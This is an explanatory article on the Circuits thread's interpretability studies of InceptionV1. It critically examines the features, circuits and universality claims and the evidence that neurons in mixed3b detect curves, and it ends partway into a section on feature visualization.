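# What the InceptionV1 studies showed about features, circuits and universality in neural networks

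## InceptionV1 and the three claims

InceptionV1 is a neural network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, many of them breeds of dog. Researchers at Google built it in 2014 under the name GoogLeNet, and it set a new state of the art in that year's ImageNet competition. Six years later, a group based mainly at OpenAI studied the trained network to find out whether a person can understand what its individual neurons do and how the connections between them produce that behavior. The group published its results in the online journal Distill as a series of short articles called the Circuits thread.

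*Zoom In* opened the thread on March 10, 2020 and made three claims about neural networks in general. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter, who all worked at OpenAI, wrote the essay, and Chelsea Voss and a few others joined them for later articles. An overview of InceptionV1's first five layers and a study of neurons that respond to curves followed that year. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, appeared on December 8, 2020, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* on January 27, 2021, and *Curve Circuits*, by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, on January 30. The thread ran until April 2021. Researchers who went on to study transformers, the networks behind current language models, say on the home page of their own series, Transformer Circuits, that their work owes a great deal to the thread.

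Distill's threads were an experimental publishing format for earlier-stage work than its full papers, and Distill told readers to treat the content as "early stage exploratory research". The thread's existing authors decided which new articles to admit, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. This is a lighter filter than ordinary peer review, so confidence in the claims has to come from the experiments.

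### What a convolutional network computes

A neuron takes in many numbers and gives out one. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts out zero if the total is negative. This last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b, the output is

max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

Researchers call this output the neuron's activation, and say that the neuron fires when its activation is above zero. Neurons come in layers. The first layer takes in the color values of the pixels, and each later layer takes in the activations of the layer before. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time to improve the network's answers. Without the ReLU, a network of twenty layers could compute only what a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself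 a weighted sum.

In a convolutional network, each neuron takes its input from a small window of the previous layer, and the network applies the same neuron, with the same weights, at every position in the image. The weight from neuron *a* at one position to neuron *b* at another therefore depends only on the offset between the positions. Identical curves in the top left and bottom right corners produce the same response in two places, so the network only has to learn to detect the curve once. Each neuron outputs a map with one activation for each position, which engineers often call a channel. The Circuits thread counts each whole channel as one neuron.

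*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) describes the weights between two convolutional layers as an array with four dimensions: horizontal offset, vertical offset, input neuron and output neuron. The weights between one input neuron and one output neuron form a two-dimensional grid, often 5×5. When the input neuron fires at a given position in the grid, a positive weight there raises the output neuron's activation (excitation) and a negative weight lowers it (inhibition).

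Suppose, as an invented example, that the earlier neuron fires on short horizontal edges, and that the grid has positive numbers along its middle row and negative numbers everywhere else. The later neuron then fires when edges line up across the middle of the window. If horizontal edges fill the whole window, the negative numbers can outweigh the positive ones and keep the neuron at zero. Someone who knew only the grid and what the earlier neuron does could work out that the later neuron detects a single horizontal line and ignores a striped texture. The thread's analysis of circuits consists largely of reading grids in this way.

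### The network under study

ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs. The competition version has 1,000 categories, some hard to tell apart. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the difficulty with a Siberian husky and an Eskimo dog. About a hundred of the categories are kinds of dog, which helps explain why so many of the network's neurons respond to snouts, ears and fur. The labels name only the category, not features such as curves or snouts.

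InceptionV1 takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. It has three ordinary convolutional layers, then nine more elaborate ones whose names begin with "mixed", and finally a layer that turns the result into a score for each category. The neurons that the thread examined most closely lie between the first layer and mixed4e.

| Layer | Positions in the grid | Neurons in the 2014 design |
|---|---|---|
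| conv2d0 | 112×112 | 64 |
| conv2d1 | 56×56 | 64 |
| conv2d2 | 56×56 | 192 |
| mixed3a | 28×28 | 256 |
| mixed3b | 28×28 | 480 |
| mixed4a | 14×14 | 512 |
| mixed4b | 14×14 | 512 |
| mixed4c | 14×14 | 512 |
| mixed4d | 14×14 | 528 |
| mixed4e | 14×14 | 832 |

The number of neurons grows with depth while the grid gets coarser, so a late neuron covers a large part of the image and can respond to something as big as a head. The first five layers have 1,056 neurons in total. The whole network has around 10,000, according to Distill, few enough that a group of people could hope to examine them one at a time. The 2014 design has about 6.8 million weights, which is too many to examine that way. Researchers refer to a neuron by its layer and number, so 4e:55 is neuron 55 in mixed4e.

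Each mixed layer runs several convolutions side by side, with windows of 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5, and joins their outputs. A 5×5 convolution over hundreds of neurons takes a lot of computation, so Szegedy and colleagues placed a 1×1 convolution, which takes less, in front of it to shrink the input. In mixed3b, this bottleneck reduces 256 input neurons to 32 before the 5×5 convolution produces its 96 outputs.

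The bottleneck makes the grids harder to read, because the network contains no direct weight between a neuron in mixed3a and a neuron in that branch of mixed3b. The group therefore multiplied the two convolutions together. If U(a, k) is the weight from neuron *a* to bottleneck neuron *k*, and V(Δx, Δy, k, b) is the weight from *k* to neuron *b* at a given offset, the combined weight from *a* to *b* is the sum of U(a, k) · V(Δx, Δy, k, b) over all *k*. These combined weights, called expanded weights, leave out the ReLU inside the bottleneck, so they only approximate what the network does.

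Voss and colleagues use the same method to look back across whole layers and describe a case where it misleads. One neuron in mixed3b detects the boundaries of objects. A neuron two layers earlier both excites and inhibits it, through different routes that matter for different images. These effects cancel in the product, so the grid shows hardly any connection even though the connection is strong.

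The name InceptionV1 also refers to more than one set of weights. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), a later re-examination of the same network, reports that a widely available conversion of the model to other software introduced small differences in one normalization step that significantly changed the model's behavior. There is also a retrained variant with visibly cleaner weights in its first layer. The thread's detailed findings are about the original trained network.

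### What researchers disagreed about

In the traditional account of deep learning, each layer combines features from the layer below into more abstract ones, from edges to shapes to parts of objects to whole objects. In 2020 researchers disagreed about whether trained networks work this way. According to Olah and colleagues, many people thought it almost trivial that neurons are meaningful, while many others were deeply skeptical.

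Some skeptics argued that networks rely mostly on texture and local structure, as Geirhos and colleagues did in 2018 for networks trained on ImageNet. Others pointed to patterns in images that people cannot perceive. Skeptics also cited evidence that neurons with an obvious interpretation matter less to the network than neurons without one, and some suspected that researchers had misread some of the famous examples.

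Olah and colleagues thought part of the trouble was that people lacked a clear vocabulary for distinguishing "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" from "an object detector". For example, a neuron might fire strongly on photographs of dogs. Dogs in photographs nearly always have fur, so researchers can't tell from such photographs alone whether the neuron detects dogs or fur. They need images that contain one without the other, such as a fur coat on a hanger or a smooth plastic model of a dog's head.

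### The wording of the claims

The three claims in *Zoom In* are these:

1. Features: "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks." They "correspond to directions" and "can be rigorously studied and understood".
2. Circuits: "Features are connected by weights, forming circuits." The circuits, too, "can also be rigorously studied and understood".
3. Universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

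A feature is a function that assigns a single number to each input. A direction is a linear combination of the neurons in one layer. If the neurons' activations are h₁ to hₙ, a direction has coefficients v₁ to vₙ, and its value is v₁h₁ + … + vₙhₙ. A single neuron is the simplest direction, with one coefficient set to 1 and the rest to 0. A feature is meaningful if it responds to a property people can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of a set of features and the weights that connect them.

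Olah and colleagues called the claims speculative and modeled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann's first two claims were that the cell is the unit of structure in living things, and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of the organism. Biologists still accept both. His third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, turned out to be badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it was useful to state a strong version of a belief, even at the risk of being as wrong as Schwann was in his third claim. They added that they meant their claims partly as normative ones, about how it is useful to think of networks. That makes the claims harder to refute, since a way of thinking can stay useful even when the generalization behind it fails.

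Each claim has a weak and a strong reading, and the group used both. Distill's page for the thread describes the essay as proposing "the existence of meaningful features" and of meaningful circuits. One thoroughly documented case is enough to prove this existence claim. "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks" is a general claim about how networks are built, and no collection of hand-picked cases can prove it. Olah and colleagues made another general claim when they wrote that, after thousands of hours studying neurons, they believed understandable neurons or directions were the typical case. They based this on their experience, not on a count of successes and failures.

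### Claim 1: four assertions about features

Every neuron computes some function of the image, so features exist under the bare definition. The dispute is about whether any of them are meaningful. To show that a single neuron detects a meaningful property, a researcher has to show that the property itself makes the neuron fire, rather than something that usually accompanies it, and that the neuron does not also fire for something unrelated. The group offered seven separate arguments of this kind for curve detectors. Supporting the general claim requires studying every neuron in a layer, or a random sample, rather than neurons chosen because they looked promising. It also requires including late layers and recording the failures.

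The claim that features are directions is also partly true by definition, since the essay's glossary treats the two as the same thing. It has content only as a claim about how a network stores the properties it uses. A single neuron that tracks curves is enough to show that some of these properties are stored as directions, because a neuron is a direction. The general claim is that weighted sums of activations are enough to read off nearly all such properties, and this could be false. For example, a layer might represent a property by having exactly one of two neurons fire, and no weighted sum of those two activations separates that case from the others. A researcher with a label in mind and only a few test images could also easily find a direction combining several neurons that fits by luck, because the 480 neurons of mixed3b span infinitely many directions.

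The claim that features are the "fundamental unit" of neural networks seems strong however it is read, and it needs evidence about whole layers. Even a hundred excellent curve detectors would not establish it. There would be strong support if someone listed a layer's features, replaced its activations with the values of those features, and found that the network still classified images almost as before, especially if no other way of dividing up the layer worked as well. The main obstacle is polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things.

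Olah and colleagues took their standard for rigorous study from the natural sciences: a statement about a network should be one that an experiment could refute. A single feature that passed several such tests would show that rigorous study is possible. To support the general claim, the methods would also have to work on features that nobody expected and on abstract ones deep in the network, with little enough effort that someone could repeat the work ten thousand times. The researchers conceded that some of their methods take a lot of effort for the more abstract features.

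### Claim 2: whether the weights make sense

Circuits exist by definition too, since any small group of neurons and their weights counts as one. Claim 2 adds that people can understand some circuits by reading an algorithm off their weights. This depends on Claim 1, because a grid of 25 weights means very little until one knows what the neurons at both ends respond to.

Olah and colleagues named a good test for the existence claim. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. People are good at finding stories in patterns, so an account that only describes the weights after the fact is weaker evidence than a correct prediction or a working copy of the circuit built by hand from the description.

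The claim that networks generally consist of understandable circuits is hard to establish because networks have so many weights. A neuron in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b has 25 expanded weights from each of 256 earlier neurons, or 6,400 in all. The group looked mostly at the largest weights, and Voss and colleagues wrote that they did not know how much of the explanation lay in the long tail of small ones. Establishing the claim would require showing that the small weights either barely matter or are also understandable. It would also require showing that the circuits together account for the whole model's behavior. Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a model's behavior down into statements about circuits, but understanding small circuits does not by itself show that this is possible.

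### Claim 3: features and circuits, models and tasks

Universality is the claim that features and circuits both recur across models (networks with different designs or from different training runs) and across tasks. Evidence for one of these four combinations, such as features recurring across models, provides little support for the others.

Researchers widely accept that different vision networks trained on natural images learn Gabor filters in their first layer, which are small striped patches that detect edges. Whether networks also share features in later layers was an open question. Earlier work had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but Olah and colleagues did not regard correlation as enough. A detector of fur texture in one network and a detector of dogs' bodies in another would correlate strongly and still be different features. To show that two networks share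 a feature, researchers have to characterize it in each network separately and show that the two match.

Universality is harder to show for circuits than for features, because it requires matching features in several successive layers of more than one network, and the same pattern of weights between those features in each network. Evidence that features or circuits recur across tasks has to come from networks trained on different tasks, and its strength depends on how much the tasks differ. A network trained to classify scenes predicts different labels from one trained on ImageNet, but both classify photographs, so a similar result in both is weak evidence about networks that do something else entirely.

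The general claim is that all this holds across most features, including abstract ones. In March 2020 Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal, because they had seen a couple of low-level features in several networks and did not know whether these were typical. They thought circuits research could continue if this claim were false, but not if either of the other two were. If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it on every new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to pick a few models that matter to society and start over whenever those models changed.

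## Meaningful features: the curve detectors

InceptionV1's mixed3b layer has about ten neurons known as curve detectors. Each fires most strongly for a curved line or boundary at a particular orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. The researchers expected to need a week to understand them but spent months. According to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, they are probably the best characterized neurons in the network, so they should be the best candidates for showing that meaningful features exist.

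The group chose curve detectors because they are only slightly more complex than the Gabor filters that most researchers already accepted, and much simpler than the ear and face detectors that many doubted. Researchers can also generate as many test curves as they need by computer, and the neurons are close enough to the pixels that researchers can trace all their inputs. Even so, the group described detecting curves in natural images as arguably unsolved in classical computer vision, and InceptionV1 was not trained specifically to do it.

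"This neuron detects curves" can mean several things. The weakest version is that whenever the neuron fires strongly, the image contains a curve. The group thought this was easy to show, but it doesn't establish much, because a neuron that detected clocks would pass the same test. The group therefore set out four stronger claims, which people might dispute:

- Causality: the neuron responds to the curve itself, and not to something that tends to appear alongside curves.
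- Generality: it responds to a wide variety of curves, over a wide range of radii, and largely regardless of color, brightness and texture.
- Purity: it has no second job. Other images that make it fire weakly, such as edges and angles, do so because they partly resemble curves.
- Family: the curve neurons together cover every orientation.

The family claim concerns the whole set of neurons, so it could be false even if each neuron were a perfect detector. The purity claim is the hardest to define precisely. In the glossary of *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues allow a meaningful feature to be "noisy or imperfect" without limiting the noise, so someone has to judge how much unrelated firing is too much.

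Olah and colleagues also defined curve detectors narrowly, excluding the many other neurons in the network that respond to circles, spirals, S-shapes, straight lines or sharp corners.

### Seven arguments

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. They offered these methods, none of which is specific to curves, as a toolkit for testing other features.

1. Feature visualization: a computer starts from noise and adjusts an image to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible. The result is reliably a picture of a curve.
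2. Dataset examples: the ImageNet photographs that make the neuron fire strongly contain curves at the expected orientation. Those that make it fire moderately tend to contain flawed or slightly rotated curves.
3. Synthetic examples: the neuron responds as expected to computer-drawn curves of different orientations and curvatures, and does not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners.
4. Joint tuning: when a researcher rotates a photograph that excites one curve detector, that neuron gradually stops firing and the detector for the next orientation starts.
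5. Feature implementation: a person can read a method for detecting curves off the weights that lead into the neuron.
6. Feature use: the later neurons that rely on curve detectors respond to things that involve curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. Handwritten circuits: researchers who set all the weights by hand, using their account of how the neurons work, get artificial neurons that behave much like the originals. *Curve Circuits* reports the comparison.

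Arguments 1 to 4 are about the neurons' behavior, and arguments 5 to 7 are about their weights. Dataset examples, synthetic examples and tuning curves are classic methods in visual neuroscience. A tuning curve plots a neuron's response against one property of the stimulus, such as its orientation. Olah and colleagues credited Brian Wandell with pressing them in 2019 on tuning curves and families of neurons, and said this had made their work much stronger.

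"Zoom In" concludes from the seven arguments that curves cause these neurons to fire, that each neuron responds to curves at its own orientation, and that any other stimulus that makes them fire is either rare or has a weaker effect. The arguments do not rule out a rare second kind of stimulus. Olah and his colleagues thought the arguments met the standards of evidence in neuroscience, as they understood those standards.

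The behavioral methods have different weaknesses, so it helps to use several. The network was built for photographs, but a curve in a photograph always comes with an object, a texture and a background. A drawing can show a curve alone, but it looks unlike anything in the training set. If a neuron responds to curves in both, neither problem can easily explain the result.

Feature visualization doesn't depend on a choice of test images. The group repeated the procedure with an added term that rewards variety among the generated images, and still got only curves. The same procedure produces images of unrelated subjects for some other neurons in InceptionV1, so this result is good evidence that the curve detectors don't respond about equally to two different things.

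However, an optimized image shows only what a neuron responds to most strongly. A neuron that fires strongly for curves could also fire weakly, and far more often, for something else. To check for this, the group had to look at how the neurons responded to ordinary photographs.

### Photographs that make neuron 379 fire

The group used a single neuron, 3b:379, for most of its work with photographs because some experiments took a lot of manual labor. It held that the main ideas apply to all the curve detectors in mixed3b. This is plausible because the neurons look similar in other tests, but the detailed numbers are for only one of the ten.

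A neuron that doesn't fire outputs zero however close it came to firing, so the group recorded the total before the ReLU, called the pre-activation. For 3b:379 it averages about −200 across the dataset, well below the threshold of zero, and the neuron fires in only 11% of cases. The positive values follow an exponential distribution, in which each equal increase in activation cuts the number of cases by the same factor, so strong firings are very rare.

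The group then took random samples of images at different levels of pre-activation and found an orderly progression.

| Pre-activation of 3b:379 | What the images tend to contain |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the neuron's feature visualization |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, such as ones that are too flat or slightly rotated |
| Near zero | Straight lines or no arc at all, and some curves about 45° off |
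| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45° from the neuron's best orientation |

This is what we would expect from a curve detector that compares orientations. If the neuron also detected something else, a different subject should have appeared at some level of activation, and none obviously did. Random samples at every level are also much better evidence than the usual handful of top images, which would have left out the weak activations.

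Looking at images in this way can still mislead, because each crop gives a single number, which doesn't show which part of the crop produced it. For example, many of the images that excite 3b:379 most are of clocks, so someone might conclude that the neuron detects clocks.

To check, the group used attribution, which divides a neuron's response among its inputs. Each input neuron's share of the pre-activation is its activation times its weight. The group calculated this share for every neuron in mixed3a at every position in the window, took absolute values so that inhibition would also appear, and used feature visualization to turn the results into pictures. The pictures contained curves, and the group concluded that it had not been misled by a spurious correlation.

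The division is slightly inexact because the expanded weights ignore the ReLU inside the bottleneck. Using the pictures to settle doubtful cases is also somewhat circular, because they depend on the neuron's own weights. If those weights form a curve, even a messy image is likely to yield fragments that look curved.

Nick Cammarata then did a test by hand. He labeled over 800 images without seeing how strongly each activated the neuron, drawing the same number at random from each band of 100 units of activation. He used four labels:

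- Curve: a curve at an orientation similar to that in the neuron's feature visualization, crossing most of the width of the image.
- Imperfect curve: a similar curve with at least one significant defect, such as an angle interrupting the arc.
- Unrelated: no curve.
- Opposing curve: a curve more than 45° away from the neuron's orientation.

The vast majority of images that strongly activated the neuron were labeled as curves, and images labeled as opposing curves had low activations. But the neuron also fired weakly on many images in which Cammarata had seen no curve.

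The group looked at attribution pictures for these images and found that many of the images contained subtle curves. Cammarata had also begun to see afterimages from looking at hundreds of curves, and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. The group suggested that in such cases 3b:379 is "a superhuman curve detector". This may be right, but the group was using pictures derived from the neuron to overrule Cammarata, whose judgment was supposed to be a check on it.

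Hiding the activations protected the labels from one kind of bias, but Cammarata still knew the hypothesis, had studied these neurons closely, and was judging each image by its resemblance to the neuron's feature visualization. A second labeler with no stake in the answer would have helped a good deal, especially for faint curves. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), a study of a newer type of image network, included outside raters. The researchers rated neurons and other features for interpretability without knowing which was which, then had 16 people from outside the field do the same, and the two groups agreed. The same kind of check would be easy to run on 3b:379, because people don't need to understand neural networks to say whether a photograph contains a curve.

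### How much the weak firings matter

Cammarata's sample contained as many images from rare, strong activations as from common, weak ones. To describe the neuron's normal behavior, the group had to weight the labels by how often each level of activation occurs across ImageNet. After weighting, the strong activations were too rare to see on the graph. Neuron 3b:379 usually doesn't activate, and when it does, it usually activates weakly, often for images without an obvious curve.

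The group argued that a count of cases is the wrong measure, because a strong firing has more effect on the rest of the network than a weak one. It proposed "contribution to expected value" instead. The expected value is the neuron's average activation, and each case contributes in proportion to its size:

contribution of a range of activations = sum of (activation × probability) over that range.

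In a hypothetical example, a neuron fires 1,000 times, and its activations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 100, so they add up to 100,000. About 50 of the firings, or 5%, are above 300. In an exponential distribution, the values above any threshold average that threshold plus the mean, so these 50 firings average 400 and add up to about 20,000, or 20% of the total. The weakest 500 firings contribute only about 15%.

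The same fact implies that if the mean is *m*, the share of firings above *t* times *m* is e⁻ᵗ, and those firings account for (1 + t)e⁻ᵗ of the expected value. When *t* is 3, these shares are about 5% and 20%.

By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of 3b:379's output. The group considered the measure conservative and the result consistent with a curve detector. It attributed the rest to labeling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire.

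The measure is reasonable because an activation twice as large has twice the effect on the next neuron's weighted sum. Some later steps use max pooling, which passes on only the largest activation in a neighborhood, and this makes strong firings even more important. But later neurons also add up inputs from many positions, so many weak firings side by side could have a real effect. A plain count of firings would give curves a smaller share than 55%, because curves cluster at high activations.

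Still, the other 45% comes from images that a person looking for curves labeled as something else. Clear curves at any one orientation are rare in photographs, so 55% is far more than a neuron firing at random would achieve and is strong evidence that 3b:379 has a lot to do with curves. It is weaker evidence for purity, which requires the other 45% to be mostly overlooked curves and noise. Changing a few labels at low activations could also shift the estimate, because most firings are in that range and each labeled image there represents many others.

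A second problem is that the neuron barely fires or doesn't fire for most of the images that Cammarata's labels would classify as curves, once they are weighted by frequency. Expected value can't detect this problem. Images that don't activate the neuron add nothing to the expected value, so a detector that missed nine curves out of ten could score as well as one that detected them all.

Researchers usually show misses with a precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of firings that are correct, and recall is the share of real curves that make the neuron fire. The group didn't provide a precision-recall curve because cases where the neuron doesn't fire would dominate the recall figure, and most of those cases might be labeling errors.

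A made-up example shows why this is a fair concern. Suppose a million crops include 1,000 with a real curve at the right orientation, and a perfect detector fires for exactly those 1,000. If the labeler mistakenly sees a curve in 1% of the other crops, the labels will include almost 10,000 false curves. The perfect detector will then appear to have a recall of about 9%.

So the labels can't measure recall, and a low recall figure would have meant little. But this doesn't show that the neuron's recall is good. The obvious follow-up is to have several people re-examine the images that Cammarata labeled as curves but that didn't activate the neuron. If most don't contain a proper curve, the group's explanation holds. If most do, 3b:379 responds to some narrower property that only certain curves have.

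### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

Curves in ImageNet are too rare and too varied for a systematic study, and they aren't labeled by radius or orientation. The group therefore began to control the curves it showed the network.

"Curve Detectors" took photographs that activate one curve detector, rotated them, and recorded the responses of the whole family. Each neuron's response formed a rough bell curve around the orientation it responds to most. As one neuron's response fell, the next one's rose. This is the joint tuning described in argument 4, and it supports the idea that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing. It can't show what that thing is, because rotating a photograph of a clock also rotates the hands, the numerals and the wall behind it.

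The researchers generated images of simple curves, varied their orientation and curvature, and plotted each neuron's response as a heatmap. Some drawings activated neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their dataset average. Whatever the shape of the distribution, at most one in 577 dataset activations can be that far above the average, and the true proportion is probably much smaller. Each neuron responded most strongly to curves similar in orientation and curvature to those in its feature visualization.

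The drawings are better evidence for causality than the photographs, because a plain arc has no clock face, wheel or fur, and the experimenter decided what to put in the image. The group based its claim about causality mainly on feature visualization and attribution, which involve more interpretation. The drawings show that a curve is enough to make the neuron fire, but they can't show that the neuron is pure, meaning that nothing else makes it fire.

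The region of strong response in the heatmaps is roughly triangular because a neuron responds to tightly curved arcs over a wide range of orientations and to flatter arcs over a narrower range. The group attributed this to geometry, since a more strongly curved line contains more curve orientations. A full circle contains all of them, and a straight line contains none. A neuron that detected only overall direction would not be expected to produce this pattern.

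The curve detectors also respond somewhat to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations. The group regarded this as a natural extension of curve detection, since a straight edge can be seen as a curve with an infinite radius. But perhaps the neurons respond to any shape with the right orientation.

To test that, the group drew angles with straight sides. The responses formed two lines on the heatmap. Each line marked the orientations where one side of the angle ran along the tangent of the neuron's curve. The response was strongest where the two lines met, at the angle that most resembled the curve. The group then made a series of shapes that changed gradually from a sharp angle into a smooth arc. The peak response rose with each step, and the space between the two lines filled in to form the triangle.

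This is a good experiment because the rival explanation, that the neurons respond only to direction, predicts that they should respond about as well to the angle as to the arc. The group couldn't draw every shape, so an untested one might still excite the neurons, but angles were a sensible choice.

The analysis of angles also makes the group's account of purity more convincing. Calling every weak response a "natural extension" of curve detection is risky, because with enough ingenuity almost anything resembles a curve. For angles, the group worked out which parts of the angle caused the response and showed that the response grows as the angle gets rounder. Many of the photographs behind the unexplained 45% have not been analyzed this way.

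The group also changed the color of the drawings and tested both outlines and filled shapes. These changes made little difference to the detectors' responses, as the group had also found with photographs. The invariance isn't perfect, however. Olah and colleagues note that curve detectors fire more when the two sides of the curve have different colors, and when small lines run perpendicular to the curve.

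The group also used the curve neurons to trace curves in images. One prototype fitted a smooth line by adjusting its equation rather than individual pixels. Another added neurons that respond to butterflies and traced the outlines of butterflies automatically. The group made no detailed comparison with existing software and expected specialized algorithms to do better. The prototypes suggest that the neurons detect curves in a fair range of images, but they don't measure how well.

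The heatmaps also show thin wisps running through the triangles. In these wisps, a change in orientation or curvature that a person can barely see makes the activation jump or drop by several standard deviations. The group concluded that curve detectors are "fragile and non-robust", and observed the same problem in other families, as early as the edge detectors of conv2d1.

This complicates the claim of generality. The neurons generally respond to a wide variety of curves, and the overall shape of their tuning curves falls off smoothly, but the response to any particular curve can be well above or below what one would expect from this general pattern. The group found these failures by varying only two properties. An image has about 50,000 pixels, each of which can change separately, so the group expected that a deliberate search for bad cases would find much worse ones.

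In 2024, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* independently repeated the test with drawn curves on the original neurons and found the same basic response, after correcting the software conversion that had changed the model's behavior. Unlike the evidence from hand-labeled photographs, the evidence from drawn curves therefore doesn't depend on one neuron or one person's judgment.

### Gaps in the family

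The group summarized the family's behavior in a radial tuning curve. Orientation runs around a circle, and distance from the center shows how strongly each neuron responds, so ten well-spaced detectors look like the petals of a flower. If the family covers every orientation, the petals leave no gaps.

The curve detectors in mixed3b leave gaps in the orientations they cover, with two large ones at the top of the plot and smaller ones at the bottom. According to the group, one reason is that the layer also has double curve detectors, which respond to curves at two different orientations and help fill the gaps.

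The ten neurons with a single orientation each form a fairly pure family, but they don't cover the full circle. Including the double detectors covers more of the circle, but then some members of the family respond to two different things. The claim that curve neurons collectively span all orientations is therefore too strong for the ten neurons alone. Later work found more detectors at several of the missing orientations, as combinations of neurons.

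The group found curve neurons in four consecutive layers, from conv2d2 to mixed4a, and their coverage changes from layer to layer. In conv2d2 they are crude: some respond to several small curves nested inside one another, and others to a line with shorter lines sticking out of it. They also respond weakly to curves 180° from their main orientation, and the group called these responses echoes. Echoes persist in mixed3a but are gone by mixed3b. The clean behavior of the ten neurons is therefore specific to mixed3b, which gave the group good reason to study that layer in detail.

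When the researchers sorted all the neurons in the first five layers into families, they described the categories as ad hoc and human-made, though they suspected that some were real. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) instead grouped features automatically, by how a layer's responses change when the same images are rotated and reflected. Applied to mixed3b, the method produced clusters that matched feature types the earlier researchers had proposed, and it distinguished curves from lines by their different symmetries. Because it did not start from a person's list of categories, this result makes it less likely that the curve family is an accident of how people sort pictures.

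In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) explain the gaps differently. They agree that the neurons cover orientation coarsely, and argue that the neurons are slices of a single continuous structure in the network's activations. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, so it is partly a revision by someone who did the original work.

Their method rewrites the activations as a sum of a few blocks, each of which can have several dimensions, whereas a single neuron or direction has one. They found one block that stays active for curves at every orientation. When they rotated a drawn curve through a full turn, the block's values traced a closed loop. The loop has components that repeat once, twice and three times per turn, which account for 59%, 18% and 12% of its variance.

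The component that repeats twice per full rotation has the same value when a curve is turned by 180°. Fel and colleagues use it to explain why some curve neurons respond to both orientations. They also compared their result with a random baseline, because a large enough set of repeating components can describe any loop.

If they are right, no single neuron has its peak at the orientations in the gaps, but the network can still represent curves there. The claim about family would then hold for the network's activations as a whole but not for the ten neurons. The number of curve detectors would also have no deep significance, since it would not determine how many orientations the network can represent.

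### From curves to cups

In mixed4a, the layer after mixed3b, it becomes hard to say what counts as a curve detector. Neuron 4a:406 responds to upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles for no obvious reason. The photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the group decided that it is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions.

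Neither drawn curves nor photographs alone would have been enough to interpret both neurons. A researcher using only drawn curves might have recorded 4a:406 as a slightly defective curve detector, but the photographs gave a simpler explanation that also covers the odd angles. For 3b:379, the photographs were misleading because they suggested clocks, while the drawings pointed to curves.

The group used 4a:406 as an example of how subjective interpretation can be. People tend to think of curves as abstract and coffee cups as objects, and most of the network's layers fit that division. Mixed4a is a transition between the two, so categorizing its features requires judgment.

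Either description would make 4a:406 a meaningful feature, since "upward-facing curve" and "rim of a cup" both describe a property. But they lead a researcher to expect different responses from the neuron. A curve detector should respond to a rainbow much more than a detector of cup rims would. The description would also affect a researcher's initial idea of what the weights between this neuron and a later one are for.

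## Causal evidence: what feature visualization shows

Feature visualization is the first of the seven arguments about curve detectors, and the thread also used it on nearly every other neuron. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, every pixel that differs from the starting noise "is there because it caused the neuron to activate more strongly", and this "establishes a causal link". Olah and colleagues use the same phrase about the curve detectors and about a neuron that responds to dog heads. Other researchers have tested how much feature visualizations reveal about a neuron, mostly on InceptionV1.

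### How the images are made

The method comes from *Feature Visualization* (2017), an earlier Distill article. A computer starts with an image x of random noise and runs it through the network to get the activation a(x) of the chosen neuron. It then calculates the gradient, which gives, for every color value in the image, how much the activation would rise or fall if that value increased slightly. Finally, it changes all the values a little in the direction that raises the activation:

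new x = x + η · ∇a(x).

Here ∇a(x) is the gradient and η is a small number that sets the step size. The gradient is accurate only for small changes, so the computer recalculates it and repeats the step many times. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

Without further constraints, optimizing an image to excite a neuron tends to produce noisy patterns that mean nothing to a person. Researchers therefore add constraints, called regularization. For example, they shift or rotate the image slightly at random during optimization, which favors patterns that still excite the neuron after a small movement. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* also lists random scaling, penalties for differences between neighboring pixels, and a second network that has learned what images usually look like.

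To search for more than one pattern, the computer can optimize several images together. In simplified form, it maximizes

a(x₁) + … + a(xₖ) + λ · D(x₁, …, xₖ),

where D is larger when the images differ more, and λ sets how much this diversity counts. If λ is too small, the images may all come out alike. If it is too large, they may differ in ways that have little to do with the neuron. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, note that researchers had tuned the method's settings mostly on the original GoogLeNet. InceptionV1 should therefore be a favorable case for it.

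### The argument for a causal link

The causal argument has three premises:

1. The starting image is noise, so any recognizable pattern must have come from the optimization.
2. The computer changes the image only in ways that raise the neuron's activation.
3. The computer doesn't copy from photographs, so an object can't appear merely because it often accompanies whatever the neuron detects.

It follows that the pattern in the finished image makes the neuron fire.

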